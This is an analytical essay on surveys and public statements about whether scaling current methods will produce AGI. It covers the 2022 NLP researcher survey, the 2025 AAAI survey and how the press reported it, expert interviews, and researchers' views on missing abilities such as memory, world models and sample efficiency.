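The Georgetown survey covered what drives AI progress in general, while two other surveys polled researchers on one of the four usual answers, that existing methods only need to be scaled up. In 2022, 83% of the language-processing researchers who took a side rejected a strong version of this view. In 2025, 76% of those who answered a similar question from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought scaling was unlikely to produce AGI. Neither vote covered what was missing, but the 2022 survey also included a single-choice question about future advances, and the most popular choice wasn't one of the four usual answers.

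### The language-processing survey

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of AI that deals with human language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the field on about 30 disputed questions in May and June 2022. Of the 480 people who finished, the results cover only the 327 who had written at least two papers for the field's main conferences since 2019. They were about 5% of the 6,323 people who met that standard. Academics made up 73% of them, and Americans made up 58%, compared with 35% of the field's professional association. Twitter was the most common way of hearing about the survey, at 37%.

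One statement was a strong form of the computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 argument that general methods which exploit more computation eventually outperform others. Respondents judged whether, given all the compute and data "that could come to exist this century", "scaled-up implementations of ..." would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP. They could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. There was no neutral option, but they could call the question ill-posed or say they knew too little. Among those who took a side, 17% agreed or weakly agreed.

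The word "any" makes the statement easy to reject, because one important problem that scaling can't solve is enough to make it false. Even a researcher who expected scaling to solve nineteen out of twenty important problems should have disagreed. But the result is more informative because the statement assumes all the resources this century might produce. A shortage of chips or data was therefore a poor reason to disagree, so most of the 83% probably thought the techniques themselves would fall short.

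In answer to another question, 57% agreed that recent work on large-scale models was a significant step towards AGI, a term Michael and colleagues left respondents to define for themselves. Since 83% rejected the claim about scaling, at least about 40% must have held both views. They saw scale as part of the way to AGI but thought that some problems in language alone would need something more.

### What researchers expected each other to say

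After each group of statements, respondents predicted what percentage of their peers would agree, choosing one of five ranges from 0–20% to 80–100%. Michael and colleagues took the idea from surveys of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, who suspected that a field's received wisdom often reflects what people think their colleagues believe. Michael and colleagues averaged the predictions by counting each range as its midpoint.

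| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques would solve practically any important problem | 17% | 47% |
| Explicit linguistic structure will be necessary for some important problems | 50% | 31–38% |
| Strong built-in assumptions, designed by experts, will be necessary for some important problems | 51% | 32–39% |
| One of the five most-cited systems of 2030 will probably draw clearly on linguistics or cognitive science | 61% | 42–49% |
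| The field focuses too much on scaling up | 72% | 58% |
| The field should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |

Some predictions appear as ranges because the team reported only that respondents underestimated support for those three statements by 12 to 19 points. "Linguistic structure" means explicit representations of grammar or word meaning that are given to a system rather than learned from text. A built-in assumption, or inductive bias, limits what a system can learn or steers it towards certain patterns. One example is a set of grammatical principles that the system's designers take to be common to all languages.

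The 30-point gap on scaling was the largest in the survey. Part of it may come from ignorance. A researcher with no idea what colleagues think would sensibly choose the 40–60% range, and if everyone did that, respondents would appear to overestimate support for any unpopular statement. But ignorance can't explain the predictions about linguistic structure and built-in assumptions, which averaged well below half even though about half of respondents agreed with those statements. Respondents underestimated their field's interest in linguistics, which makes it more likely that they also overestimated its faith in scale.

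The predictions may also have been right about the field, and the sample unrepresentative. For the scaling statement, this would mean that people who disagreed were more than four times as likely to reply as people who agreed. Self-selection that strong seems unlikely, even in a survey that spread largely through social media.

Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of the newest large models had given a false impression of what most researchers thought. Respondents may also have had mainly men's opinions in mind, because their predictions were closer to the men's answers than the women's when 65% of women but only 42% of men thought linguistic structure was necessary. Such misjudgments can affect what gets studied, because a young researcher may drop a promising topic after wrongly concluding that reviewers won't value it. They also make conference talk and social media poor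 guides to what researchers think about AGI.

Respondents who doubted scaling didn't agree on what else was needed. At least a third of all respondents rejected the claim about scaling but didn't think that linguistic structure was necessary. Nor did the field divide neatly into two camps. The strongest cluster of opinion the team found, which it called "scaling maximalism", accounted for only 11.7% of the variation in answers. People who thought a text-only model could understand language were somewhat more likely to trust scaling.

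### A single choice among sources of progress

Another question in the same survey came closer to asking about obstacles. Respondents had to choose where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from. The options were hardware and data scaling, algorithmic improvements in machine learning, data procurement and labelling practices, problem formulation and task design, and a write-in answer.

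The most popular answer, with 33%, was problem formulation and task design, which means deciding what to ask a system to do and how to tell whether it has succeeded. For example, the field changed when researchers began to treat translation, summarising and answering questions as the single task of continuing a piece of text. Respondents had expected hardware and data scaling to be the most popular answer, and only 12% predicted that problem formulation would come first.

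A poll limited to new algorithms, data, hardware and scale would have excluded the winning option. Some of its supporters might then have chosen "new algorithms" as the closest match, since a better formulation is a new idea, but a laboratory acting on their view would start by designing better tasks. The actual poll may also have split the vote for data, since one option combined data scaling with hardware and another covered collecting and labelling data. The question was about advances in NLP, so it resembles a poll on the main obstacle to AGI more in format than in subject.

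### Who answered the AAAI survey

The second vote was about AGI itself. Francesca Rossi of IBM, then AAAI's president, chose 24 experienced researchers for a panel on the future of AI research, which worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025. The panel's final report (AAAI, 2025) covers 17 topics and includes the results of a survey of the AAAI community. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

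Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, but only 31% answered those on embodied AI, which learns and acts through a body. AAAI warns that the embodied AI respondents were self-selected. The published percentages suggest that about a third of all respondents answered the questions on AI agents, and about a third answered those on ethics and safety. Shares such as 68.86%, 54.49% and 59.28% on AI agents fit a group of 167 people, and most of those on ethics and safety fit a group of 160.

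The number of people who answered the questions on AGI is unclear, although news reports usually quote the 76% next to the full 475 respondents. If turnout was as low as for embodied AI, about 112 of 147 people doubted that scaling would be enough; if it was as high as for reasoning, about 200 of 261 did. Even with the smaller group, the margin of error would be about 7 points, so chance alone couldn't have produced the majority. Self-selection is harder to rule out, and its direction is uncertain, because people who hope to build AGI and people who are tired of hearing about it both had a reason to choose the topic.

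### What counts as a current approach

According to AAAI, 76% of respondents considered "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. The meaning of that result depends on what they counted as current, because reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 appeared while the panel was working. A respondent could have counted the reinforcement learning used to train these models as a current approach and doubted that more of it would be enough, or could have seen it as the kind of new method that critics of scaling had been calling for.

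AAAI's chapter on reasoning doesn't settle the matter. It describes research on "large reasoning models" as an attempt to fix weaknesses in language models, alongside efforts to combine language models with symbolic methods. This suggests reasoning models were an addition to the approach whose future was in doubt, but they were already in use when the report came out in March 2025, and developers could scale them up too.

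Agents raise the same problem. An agent carries out a task over many steps, often with a language model choosing each one. AAAI's chapter on agents describes a surge in startups selling them in late 2024. Language models were the most common technique in the agents that respondents used, at 29%. Someone who thinks of an agent as a language model with tools would count it among current approaches, but someone who sees it as a new kind of system might not.

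Symbolic methods, which are programs that work with explicit rules and facts, such as proof checkers, complicate the question further. They are among the oldest methods in AI, but engineers still use them to verify computer chips and plan complex operations, so they are current too. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84% of respondents thought neural networks alone were insufficient for AGI, 8 points more than the share who doubted scaling. If the same people answered both questions, some thought neural networks wouldn't be enough but didn't call scaling current approaches unlikely to work. They may have counted symbolic methods among those approaches, or they may just have been less sure about scaling.

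People who see the result as strong evidence against reaching AGI through language models can also point to the breadth of the phrase "current AI approaches". If scaling up everything in use at the time was unlikely to produce AGI, scaling up language models alone was at least as unlikely. On this reading, reports that mentioned only language models understated the doubt. The argument assumes that respondents took the phrase literally, so it fails for any who were thinking only of larger chatbots and would have been more hopeful about reasoning models or agents.

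### What "unlikely" leaves open

The published result is compatible with different average estimates because "unlikely" doesn't specify a probability. Suppose the 76% all thought scaling had a 30% chance of producing AGI, and everyone else thought it had a 70% chance. The average would be about 40%, which is hardly a consensus that scaling will fail. If the 76% instead thought the chance was 5%, the average would be about 21%.

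The AAAI result is also consistent with several different obstacles. Respondents might have doubted scaling because they think current methods lack something essential, or because they expect money, electricity or data to run out first. Someone in the second group might think existing methods would work with a thousand times more compute, and so see hardware as the biggest obstacle. The 2022 statement largely ruled out that answer by assuming a century's worth of resources, but the AAAI poll included no such assumption. Others might have answered "very unlikely" because they think AGI is impossible or too vague a goal to reach.

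| | NLP researchers, 2022 | AAAI respondents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any important real-world problem in NLP | AGI |
| Methods to scale up | Established existing techniques | Current AI approaches |
| Resources | All that could exist this century | Not specified |
| Doubters | 83% | 76% |

These differences make it impossible to conclude that faith in scaling grew by 7 points in three years. AGI is a harder goal than solving problems in language, which should have produced more doubt in 2025. But reasoning models and agents had widened the range of methods to scale up, which could have produced less doubt. The two votes also had different groups of respondents.

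Other parts of the AAAI survey suggest what the doubters thought was missing, though respondents weren't asked to rank the possibilities. Respondents estimated the minimum percentage of symbolic techniques that human-level reasoning would require, and AAAI reports that 61.8% put it at 50% or more. That figure is weaker evidence of support for symbolic AI than it seems, because only 24.8% put the minimum at 75% or more, while 38.2% put it at 25% or less. The remaining 37% answered at least 50% but less than 75%, and some of them may have chosen 50% because they didn't know. It is also unclear what half-symbolic reasoning would be, since "half" could refer to a system's code, its computation or the steps in its reasoning.

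Only about 55% of the sample answered on reasoning, so the 61.8% majority amounts to about a third of all respondents. Of those who answered on reasoning, 79% said it was relevant to their research.

On every topic that covered something current methods might lack, the people who cared most about it were the most likely to answer, and the same person could agree that several of these things were important. Of those who answered on embodied AI, 75% agreed that embodiment was important for the future of AI research. Of those who answered on factual accuracy, 73% considered research on new neural-network designs important or very important. Of those who answered on reasoning, 76.9% gave high importance to combining it with learning.

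When asked whether AGI should be the goal, 77% of respondents gave priority to AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% to the direct pursuit of AGI, according to an early forum post about the survey by the user van der Weij. A developer could pursue AGI and still insist on acceptable risk at every stage, but the answers suggest that most of the voters weren't trying to build AGI themselves. They may therefore have been less invested in the success of scaling than researchers at the companies doing it, and less familiar with the latest unpublished results. Still, RTInsights reports that most respondents didn't support halting AGI research until researchers can fully control such systems.

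### How the panel's members explained the result

The vote did not record reasons, so journalists asked the people behind the report for theirs. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who served on the panel, thought the gains from scaling since GPT-4 had been small and expensive, according to Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*. He said companies had invested too much to admit a mistake, so they could only invest more.

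Russell's technical argument was that current approaches all train large feedforward circuits, in which signals pass through a fixed sequence of steps from input to output. Some concepts can be written as a short program with a loop but need an enormous circuit to represent even roughly. Training such a circuit takes huge amounts of data and leaves gaps in what it has learned. His example was Go, where ordinary players can beat supposedly superhuman programs by exploiting those gaps.

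If Russell is right, a shortage of data is a symptom of the real obstacle, which is how networks represent what they learn. A supporter of scaling could answer that a language model which writes out its reasoning can repeat an operation many times, because it reads its earlier steps before producing the next one, even though each pass through the network is a fixed sequence. Whether this removes the limitation or only hides it in some cases is a technical question that a vote can't settle. Russell may also have meant only some kinds of scaling. TechFinitive's *Today's large language models may never be good enough* quotes remarks to *New Scientist* in which Russell referred to the benefits of scaling "in the conventional" sense, which leaves room for newer ways of using compute.

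Rossi gave a different explanation in *Beyond big models*, an article by Brodsky for IBM. Rossi argued that neural networks recognise statistical patterns but don't grasp the concepts behind them, which is why some models could solve Olympiad mathematics problems and still fail at simple arithmetic. Rossi proposes combining neural networks with explicit, rule-based reasoning, for instance by having a symbolic program check whether a language model's answer makes logical sense. Rossi and IBM have a project of this kind, so Rossi had professional reasons to find the approach promising.

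Both explanations fit under "new algorithms", one of the four usual answers, but they would lead to different research. Russell's would require a different way of representing knowledge, while Rossi's could keep the neural network and add a second system beside it. A third panel member, Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, discussed business prospects instead, and his forecast doesn't depend on any particular view of AGI. He told Live Science that big technological advances had usually taken 10 to 20 years to pay off, and that many AI startups would probably fail while some became wildly successful.

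### From "unlikely" to "dead end"

News reports changed the claim in several ways. Live Science introduced the phrase "dead end" and applied it to current AI models. Its article replaced "current AI approaches" with large language models, and said most of the researchers polled thought technology companies had reached a dead end that money wouldn't get them out of. Respondents had said only that scaling was unlikely to produce AGI. "Dead end" implies that companies must abandon their existing methods, but many of the doubters might have kept those methods and added to them. The article also called reasoning models an exciting path forward, especially in combination with other systems, even though developers build reasoning models from large language models.

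Other outlets changed the wording in other ways. TechSpot described the proposal as adding computing power and data to current models. Futurism's *Tip the Scales* called the result a "resounding rebuff" to the industry's habit of giving its models more hardware. Gizmodo wrote that a panel of hundreds of researchers thought the field was pursuing AGI the wrong way, but the hundreds were survey respondents and the panel had only 24 members.

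The New York Times departed furthest from the original wording. In a passage Goforth reproduces in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Around the Corner?*, the newspaper reported that more than three-quarters of respondents thought the methods behind today's technology were unlikely to lead to AGI. This leaves out scaling. A researcher who expected AGI to consist of a large language model plus a better memory would agree that scaling alone was unlikely to work but disagree with the Times's version.

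The result on symbolic methods changed in a similar way. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reported that most of AAAI's members wanted "a heavy dose" of this older kind of AI. The phrase fairly describes the view of the 61.8%, but that figure only includes people who chose to answer on reasoning, and most of the society's members gave no opinion.

Brodsky and TechSpot both said scepticism about scaling was growing, but a single survey can't show growth. The NLP results give reason to doubt that the scepticism was new. Before ChatGPT existed, five out of six researchers in the field most affected by large language models had rejected a strong claim about scaling, though they thought nearly half of their colleagues accepted it. If outsiders also overestimated AI researchers' belief in scaling, the AAAI result would have looked like a change of mind even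 if opinion had hardly moved.

The survey was also used in the argument between AI laboratories and their critics. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) contrasted the optimism of OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei with the view of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that scaling up language models wouldn't produce human-level AI. It reported that most academics in the field appeared to back LeCun. The vote is consistent with LeCun's claim about language models, but it doesn't show that the respondents supported his proposals for replacing them.

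By October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) had connected the 76% figure to diminishing returns from hardware and a shortage of good training data. The vote didn't give those reasons. They would make it count as support for the hardware and data answers, but the panel members who explained the vote had mostly blamed the methods. The same article discussed the test scores of GPT-6 Astra, a model released well over a year after the vote. Doubts about scaling still remained. In November 2026, *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) described a new report from Stanford's hundred-year study of AI, which also concluded that scaling was reaching its limits.

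## What researchers name when no list is offered

In the AAAI vote, researchers expressed doubts about scaling but had no way to say what they thought was missing. A few interviewers have asked researchers this as an open question, and since 2025 several well-known researchers have answered it publicly. They mostly name abilities that AI systems lack, such as remembering what they learn on the job. Few name a shortage of chips or data, so their answers are hard to compare with those from polls built around the usual four obstacles.

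### Interviews from 2018 to 2022

Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute came close to asking about the biggest obstacle when she interviewed 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020. *Canaries in Technology Mines* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2020) reports that she asked them to name the biggest limitations of current deep learning for achieving HLMI, defined as AI that performs like an average adult on the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. Nine of the experts worked in machine learning and five in other areas of computer science. The rest came from psychology, animal cognition, philosophy, mathematics, neuroscience and engineering.

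The interviews produced a list of 34 missing abilities. The table shows six of them, with examples added.

| Missing ability | What a system would have to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | Detect causes in data and apply them elsewhere | Realise that umbrellas don't bring rain, though the two appear together |
| Concept formation | Form and use abstract ideas | Recognise a "debt" between friends as well as between banks |
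| Common sense | Rely on background beliefs that are useful in many areas | Know that a person who has left the room can't see what happens there |
| Flexible memory | Store knowledge so that it is usable in new settings | Use a lesson from one customer's complaint with a different customer |
| Efficient learning | Learn from small amounts of data | Recognise a new animal after seeing one picture |
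| Continual learning | Keep learning as new data arrives | Improve at a job over months of doing it |

Cremer and Whittlestone kept each expert's own terms, so some entries may be the same problem under different names. Cremer's fuller analysis of the interviews, published in 2021, lists 40 entries. Neither list gives the number of experts who named each obstacle, because Cremer chose the experts for the variety of their views and didn't try to measure how common those views were.

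The 2021 analysis instead looked for issues that optimists and pessimists both cited in support of opposite conclusions. It found five: whether neural networks form abstract ideas, how well they generalise, whether they can build causal models, whether planning would emerge from training in complex enough environments, and whether they need to learn by acting on the real world. On generalisation, for example, optimists were impressed by how well networks handled test examples not seen in training, while pessimists thought the networks still lacked the kind of generalisation that intelligence requires. Optimists also thought it plausible that the field had already found all the basic ideas. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) drew on these disagreements in asking whether deep learning is enough, including whether it will learn from just a few examples, as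 the brain does.

Cremer and Whittlestone proposed another way to find the most important gap, by working out which missing ability would make the most others easier to achieve. They drew a map with arrows from each ability to those it might help achieve. Flexible memory had some of the most arrows. A system needs it to remember which action earned a delayed reward, and to retrieve old information in order to reinterpret it. The other ability with many arrows was symbol-like representation, which means breaking what the system perceives into separate, reusable parts.

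A map like this could show a main obstacle even if no two experts named the same one. But Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves and call the result preliminary. And an ability that many others depend on might be fairly easy to achieve, which would make it a good place to start but not the biggest obstacle.

Vael Gates spoke to many more researchers but asked less about obstacles. According to the archive *Interviews*, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, 92 chosen at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. The interviews were mainly about risks. Gates told researchers that AI might advance through scaling or might need a new paradigm, then asked whether and when AGI would arrive by any route, so they could answer without naming an obstacle. A small team then tagged common themes in the transcripts, and one person who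 hadn't conducted the interviews did most of the tagging.

About 75% of the researchers said at some point that AGI would arrive eventually. Among the 22% who thought it never would, the most common reason was that they couldn't see it coming out of current progress. That reason fits almost any gap on Cremer's list. Another nine said AGI wouldn't happen but also gave a date for it, so some may have been forming their opinions as they spoke. Gates published 83 of the transcripts, so someone could count the specific gaps that researchers mentioned.

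Martin Ford's book *Architects of Intelligence* (2018) contains interviews with 23 prominent people in AI. Ford didn't sort their answers into categories, but a reviewer quoted in Mind Matters (2019) noticed that they disagreed about whether the field had most of the basic tools it needed or was missing many fundamental breakthroughs. According to the reviewer, those who had built their careers on deep learning tended to expect further progress from neural networks, while those from other parts of AI tended to think that AGI would also need something like symbolic logic. If that pattern is general, a poll's result depends partly on how many people from each background answer it.

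All three sets of interviews took place before ChatGPT was released, and some of the answers are now dated. For example, Cremer's list of missing abilities included forming grammatical sentences.

### How free answers scatter

Interviews with 25 people can't show how a whole field would divide. In a survey open from 20 June to 22 July 2024 and published in March 2026, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked thousands of researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents answered freely. Because the question was about worries rather than obstacles to AGI, the ranking can't show what AGI needs, but it does show how widely answers can vary when no list is offered.

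Of the 4,260 researchers in the final dataset, 3,718 wrote an answer. The team tried sorting the answers with software, found the results unhelpful and did it by hand. One researcher read a tenth of the answers and came up with 65 categories, which the team reduced to 51. Each answer could go into up to three.

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
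| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Poor performance, such as false statements | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Slowing progress | 1.0% |
| Costs | 0.6% |

Malicious use, the most common worry, accounted for only about 394 of the 3,718 answers. It led misuse by 0.7 percentage points, and the margin of error on that lead would be about 1.5 points even if the respondents had been a random sample. The two categories were also hard to tell apart. The team defined malicious use as intentional harm and misuse as incorrect or inappropriate use, but its example of misuse was an answer about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which could fit either category.

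A broader category covering malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use would have been a much clearer winner, with nearly 25% of answers. Someone more interested in the dangers of advanced AI could have combined alignment and control, existential risk, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment into a category with up to 12% of answers, enough to beat malicious use if the other categories had stayed separate. Free answers avoid the vote splitting that a pollster's list can cause, but the people who sort them can still split or combine the votes.

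Few answers came close to naming an obstacle. About 37 people worried that progress might slow or stop. Roughly 150 mentioned poor performance, but a researcher who worries about a model making false statements in a hospital today may think the problem will be easily fixed in later models. Answers to an open question about obstacles might vary less, since the subject is narrower than everything that could go wrong with AI. Still, the answers from Cremer's 25 experts needed at least 34 categories.

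### Memory that outlasts a conversation

The Decoder, reporting on the AAAI study, wrote that AI systems still struggled with long-term planning, continual learning and a basic understanding of the real world. Several prominent researchers have since named similar gaps, and continual learning comes up especially often.

Developers normally fix a language model's weights before they release it. During a conversation, the model can use anything in its context window, the text it can take in at once, but this doesn't change the weights, so the next conversation starts from the same place. Developers can have the system save notes and read them later, which works well for facts, such as a client's name, but less well for skills. An accountant in a new job gradually learns which figures look suspicious, but often can't write down how to recognize them, so that skill can't be saved in notes.

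The obvious solution is to keep training the model on what happens at work, but this can damage what the model already knew, because the same connections store both old and new knowledge. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old examples into the new training reduces the damage but raises the cost. A company with millions of users would also have to decide which of their conversations should change a model that everyone shares.

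Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. One of his reasons was that people couldn't tell a model something and expect it to remember. He also mentioned that models were weak at using computers and at handling images and sound.

Richard Sutton went further on the same podcast a month earlier. He argued that language models learn to imitate what people would say, and have no goal in the world that would let them tell whether what they did was right. He wants systems that act, see what happens and adjust throughout their lives, without a separate training phase. Adding a better memory to a language model would therefore not solve what he sees as the main problem. The researchers Cremer interviewed had also disagreed about whether a system has to learn by acting on the world.

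Hendrycks, Song and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about memory by testing models. They describe long-term memory storage, on which GPT-5 scored zero, as perhaps the most significant bottleneck. They also warn that a very large context window can hide the problem, because a model can reread everything instead of remembering it. But on their scale, perfect memory storage would have raised GPT-5's total by only ten points, to 67%. Memory can then be the main obstacle only if it also helps with other abilities, as Cremer and Whittlestone's map suggests, or if a system with no lasting memory is much less useful than its total score implies.

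### Models of how the world behaves

Yann LeCun, who doubts that scaling up language models will be enough, says that an intelligent system needs to understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan. He thinks a world model is the way to get there. In its simplest form, a world model is a function

next state = f(current state, action)

A robot with a good version of f can plan before it moves. It generates several possible sequences of actions, applies f repeatedly to predict where each would lead, and carries out the one with the best predicted result. A system without such a function has to copy what others did in similar situations or learn by trial and error, which is dangerous near hazards such as cliffs.

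LeCun doesn't think a system can learn f from text alone, because people rarely write down things every toddler knows, such as how a cup tips over. Video has more of this information but is harder to predict. After a few seconds of film from a moving car, the leaves on the next tree could be arranged in countless ways, and a system that tries to predict every pixel wastes computation on them. LeCun proposes predicting an abstract summary of the scene, which would include the other cars but not the leaves. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that works on this.

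Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, also wants world models, but the company is building them differently from LeCun. Its Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates scenes that a user can move through, including details such as leaves. Two researchers who say that world models are missing may therefore disagree about how to build them.

Others think language models already have world models. Four scholars at the University of California, San Diego, quoted in a reader's comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, say that a world model needs only "the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed". A chatbot that can explain what would happen to a glass pushed off a table meets this standard, at least in that case. LeCun's standard is much stricter, since a robot has to predict the glass's path accurately enough to catch it. Whether world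 models are an obstacle depends on which standard AGI requires, and definitions of AGI that include physical work require a stricter one.

### Learning from few examples

Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise much worse than people do. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well, and most people would expect that student to have the better career. Sutskever described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research, though with much bigger computers.

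The technical term for what the second student has is sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gains from each example. A scaling formula shows why it matters. Suppose a system's error on a task depends on the number of training examples D as

error = k · D^(−0.1)

where k is a constant. Halving the error then takes 2^10, or 1,024, times as many examples. This is affordable for common tasks with millions of recorded examples. But many jobs consist largely of rare situations, and a new product or an unusual disease may have only a handful of examples anywhere. LeCun often makes the same point by noting that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice.

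François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, includes sample efficiency in his definition of intelligence, which is how efficiently a system turns past experience into the ability to handle new situations. According to *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, he held in 2024 that language models only appear to reason and are actually matching new problems to the huge number they have already seen. He softened this view after OpenAI's reasoning models did well on his first test. In 2025 he was still calling for systems that assemble new solutions from reusable parts, with a neural network guiding a search through possible programs. He had also co-founded a company to build them.

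A person might also learn quickly because of what they already know. The teenager at the wheel has spent 16 years learning how objects move and how other people behave, with a brain that evolved to learn such things. A supporter of scaling could say that pre-training gives a model the same kind of preparation, and that larger models need fewer examples of each new task. Sutskever answered that people also learn quickly in areas such as mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared them.

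### Reliability over long tasks

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, stressed a different weakness in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. He hadn't seen anything to suggest that more compute alone could make AI reliable "without new innovations". Reliability matters most when an agent has to complete many steps without help. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the task, then an n-step task succeeds with probability

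p^n

An agent that gets 99% of steps right finishes a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it finishes about 90% of the time. A small improvement per step can therefore look like a sudden new ability. An agent that notices and corrects its own mistakes does much better than these figures suggest, so the missing ability may be self-correction more than accuracy.

### Researchers who think nothing fundamental is missing

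The four San Diego scholars make the strongest claim on this side, that AGI already exists. They are the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the machine-learning researcher Mikhail Belkin, the linguist and computer scientist Leon Bergen and the cognitive scientist David Danks. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that after a year of discussion they concluded that current language models meet reasonable standards for AGI. She also mentions a Turing test by another team at the university, in which people chatted by text and picked GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human 73% of the time.

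On this view, weak memory is a flaw in a system that is already generally intelligent. A supporter could point out that people with severe amnesia can't form new memories but are still intelligent. This is a good argument that current systems are intelligent, but a poor one that they have reached HLMI, because several surveys define the target by the ability to do jobs, and few people with severe amnesia could hold most jobs. Will Conner, a commenter on Daily Nous, raises a different objection, suggesting that any general intelligence must be able to transfer knowledge between domains and form new goals.

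A more modest claim is that AGI hasn't arrived but needs no fundamental breakthrough. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* gives the example of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 that further scaling should take current systems to human level. He thought it plausible that AI would be doing the work of AI researchers and engineers by 2027. His forecast assumed steady improvement in algorithms and better ways of using the models, as well as more chips.

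### Missing abilities and missing inputs

The table sorts these answers into the four usual ones, using what each person has said about solutions as well as problems.

| Who | What they say is missing | Closest usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | Human-like generalisation | New algorithms |
| LeCun | World models, memory, reasoning and planning | New algorithms |
| Chollet | Efficient learning in new situations | New algorithms |
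| Sutton | Learning from experience, with goals | New algorithms, which should then scale |
| Narayanan | Reliability | New algorithms |
| Hassabis | Continual learning and world models | New algorithms and scale, about equally |
| Karpathy | Lasting memory, among several abilities | A mixture |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Long-term memory storage | None, because they measure abilities, not remedies |
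| Aschenbrenner | Nothing fundamental | Known ideas awaiting scale |
| Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks | Nothing, since AGI is here | None |

New algorithms come first in the table, but the table isn't a poll. It includes these people because they are well known and have spoken publicly, and researchers with new ideas to promote may speak publicly more often than those content with existing methods. Sutskever, LeCun and Chollet have each helped found a company based on a new research direction. That gives them a reason to say a new direction is needed, although they may have founded the companies because they already believed it.

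Sutton believes in scale but also wants a new algorithm to apply it to, so he would have to choose between the two in a single-choice poll. His 2019 essay in favour of methods that exploit more computation inspired the statement about scaling in the 2022 language-processing survey. In 2025 he criticised language models partly on the same grounds, because they depend on a limited supply of human writing, while a system that learns from its own experience could keep improving as computers get faster.

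Nobody in the table ranks data first, but sample efficiency could be counted as a data problem. Suppose a method needs a million recordings of a rare operation to learn it, and hospitals have a thousand. Either collecting a thousand times as many recordings or finding a method that learns a thousand times as much from each would close the gap. Researchers tend to call the problem algorithmic when collecting the data looks hopeless, and a data shortage when someone could pay to collect it.

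Researchers who answer an open question with "continual learning" could favor any of the four listed answers. One who wants a training rule that doesn't overwrite old knowledge would choose new algorithms. Another might choose hardware, wanting enough memory chips to give every user a separately trained copy of the model. A third might think models would learn to manage their own notes if developers trained them on records of people doing a job for months, and a fourth might expect longer context windows and larger models to solve the problem without a new method. A pollster would have to ask what they would try first to find out that they disagree.

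## The 2026 forecasting panel on what would enable or block AGI by 2040

Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) explain their forecasts in writing, which provides some of the detail missing when a researcher names continual learning as the main gap without saying how to close it. In spring 2026 the panel also answered a question about what would enable or block AGI by 2040. That sounds closer to asking about the biggest obstacle than any question in the AI Impacts or Georgetown surveys. The public summary leaves out the results, so the best evidence of what panelists see as obstacles comes from earlier LEAP rounds.

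### Who is on the panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP in June 2025 and plans to survey the panel's members about once a month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) explains that the institute wanted the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. It found computer scientists through citation counts and top-rated conference papers, and economists through their work on AI and technology. It chose industry staff who had contributed to leading models or worked at well-funded AI companies, and policy specialists from think tanks and research centres. Invited experts could also recommend others.

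The first three waves drew 339 experts: 119 in policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry and 68 in economics. Computer scientists and industry staff together made up only 45%, so the results for all experts don't show what AI researchers alone think. Murphy and colleagues found almost no difference between the four groups' forecasts. Only 7.8% of their comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 5%. But for the question about AI's limitations, they compared averages across all the limitations on the list, so the test could have missed substantial differences in how the groups ranked them.

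About 7% of the roughly 4,000 people on the institute's lists took part. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of respondents. The institute reweighted the answers to correct for these imbalances, and the main results hardly changed. Reweighting can't correct for any difference in views between the laboratory staff who replied and those who didn't.

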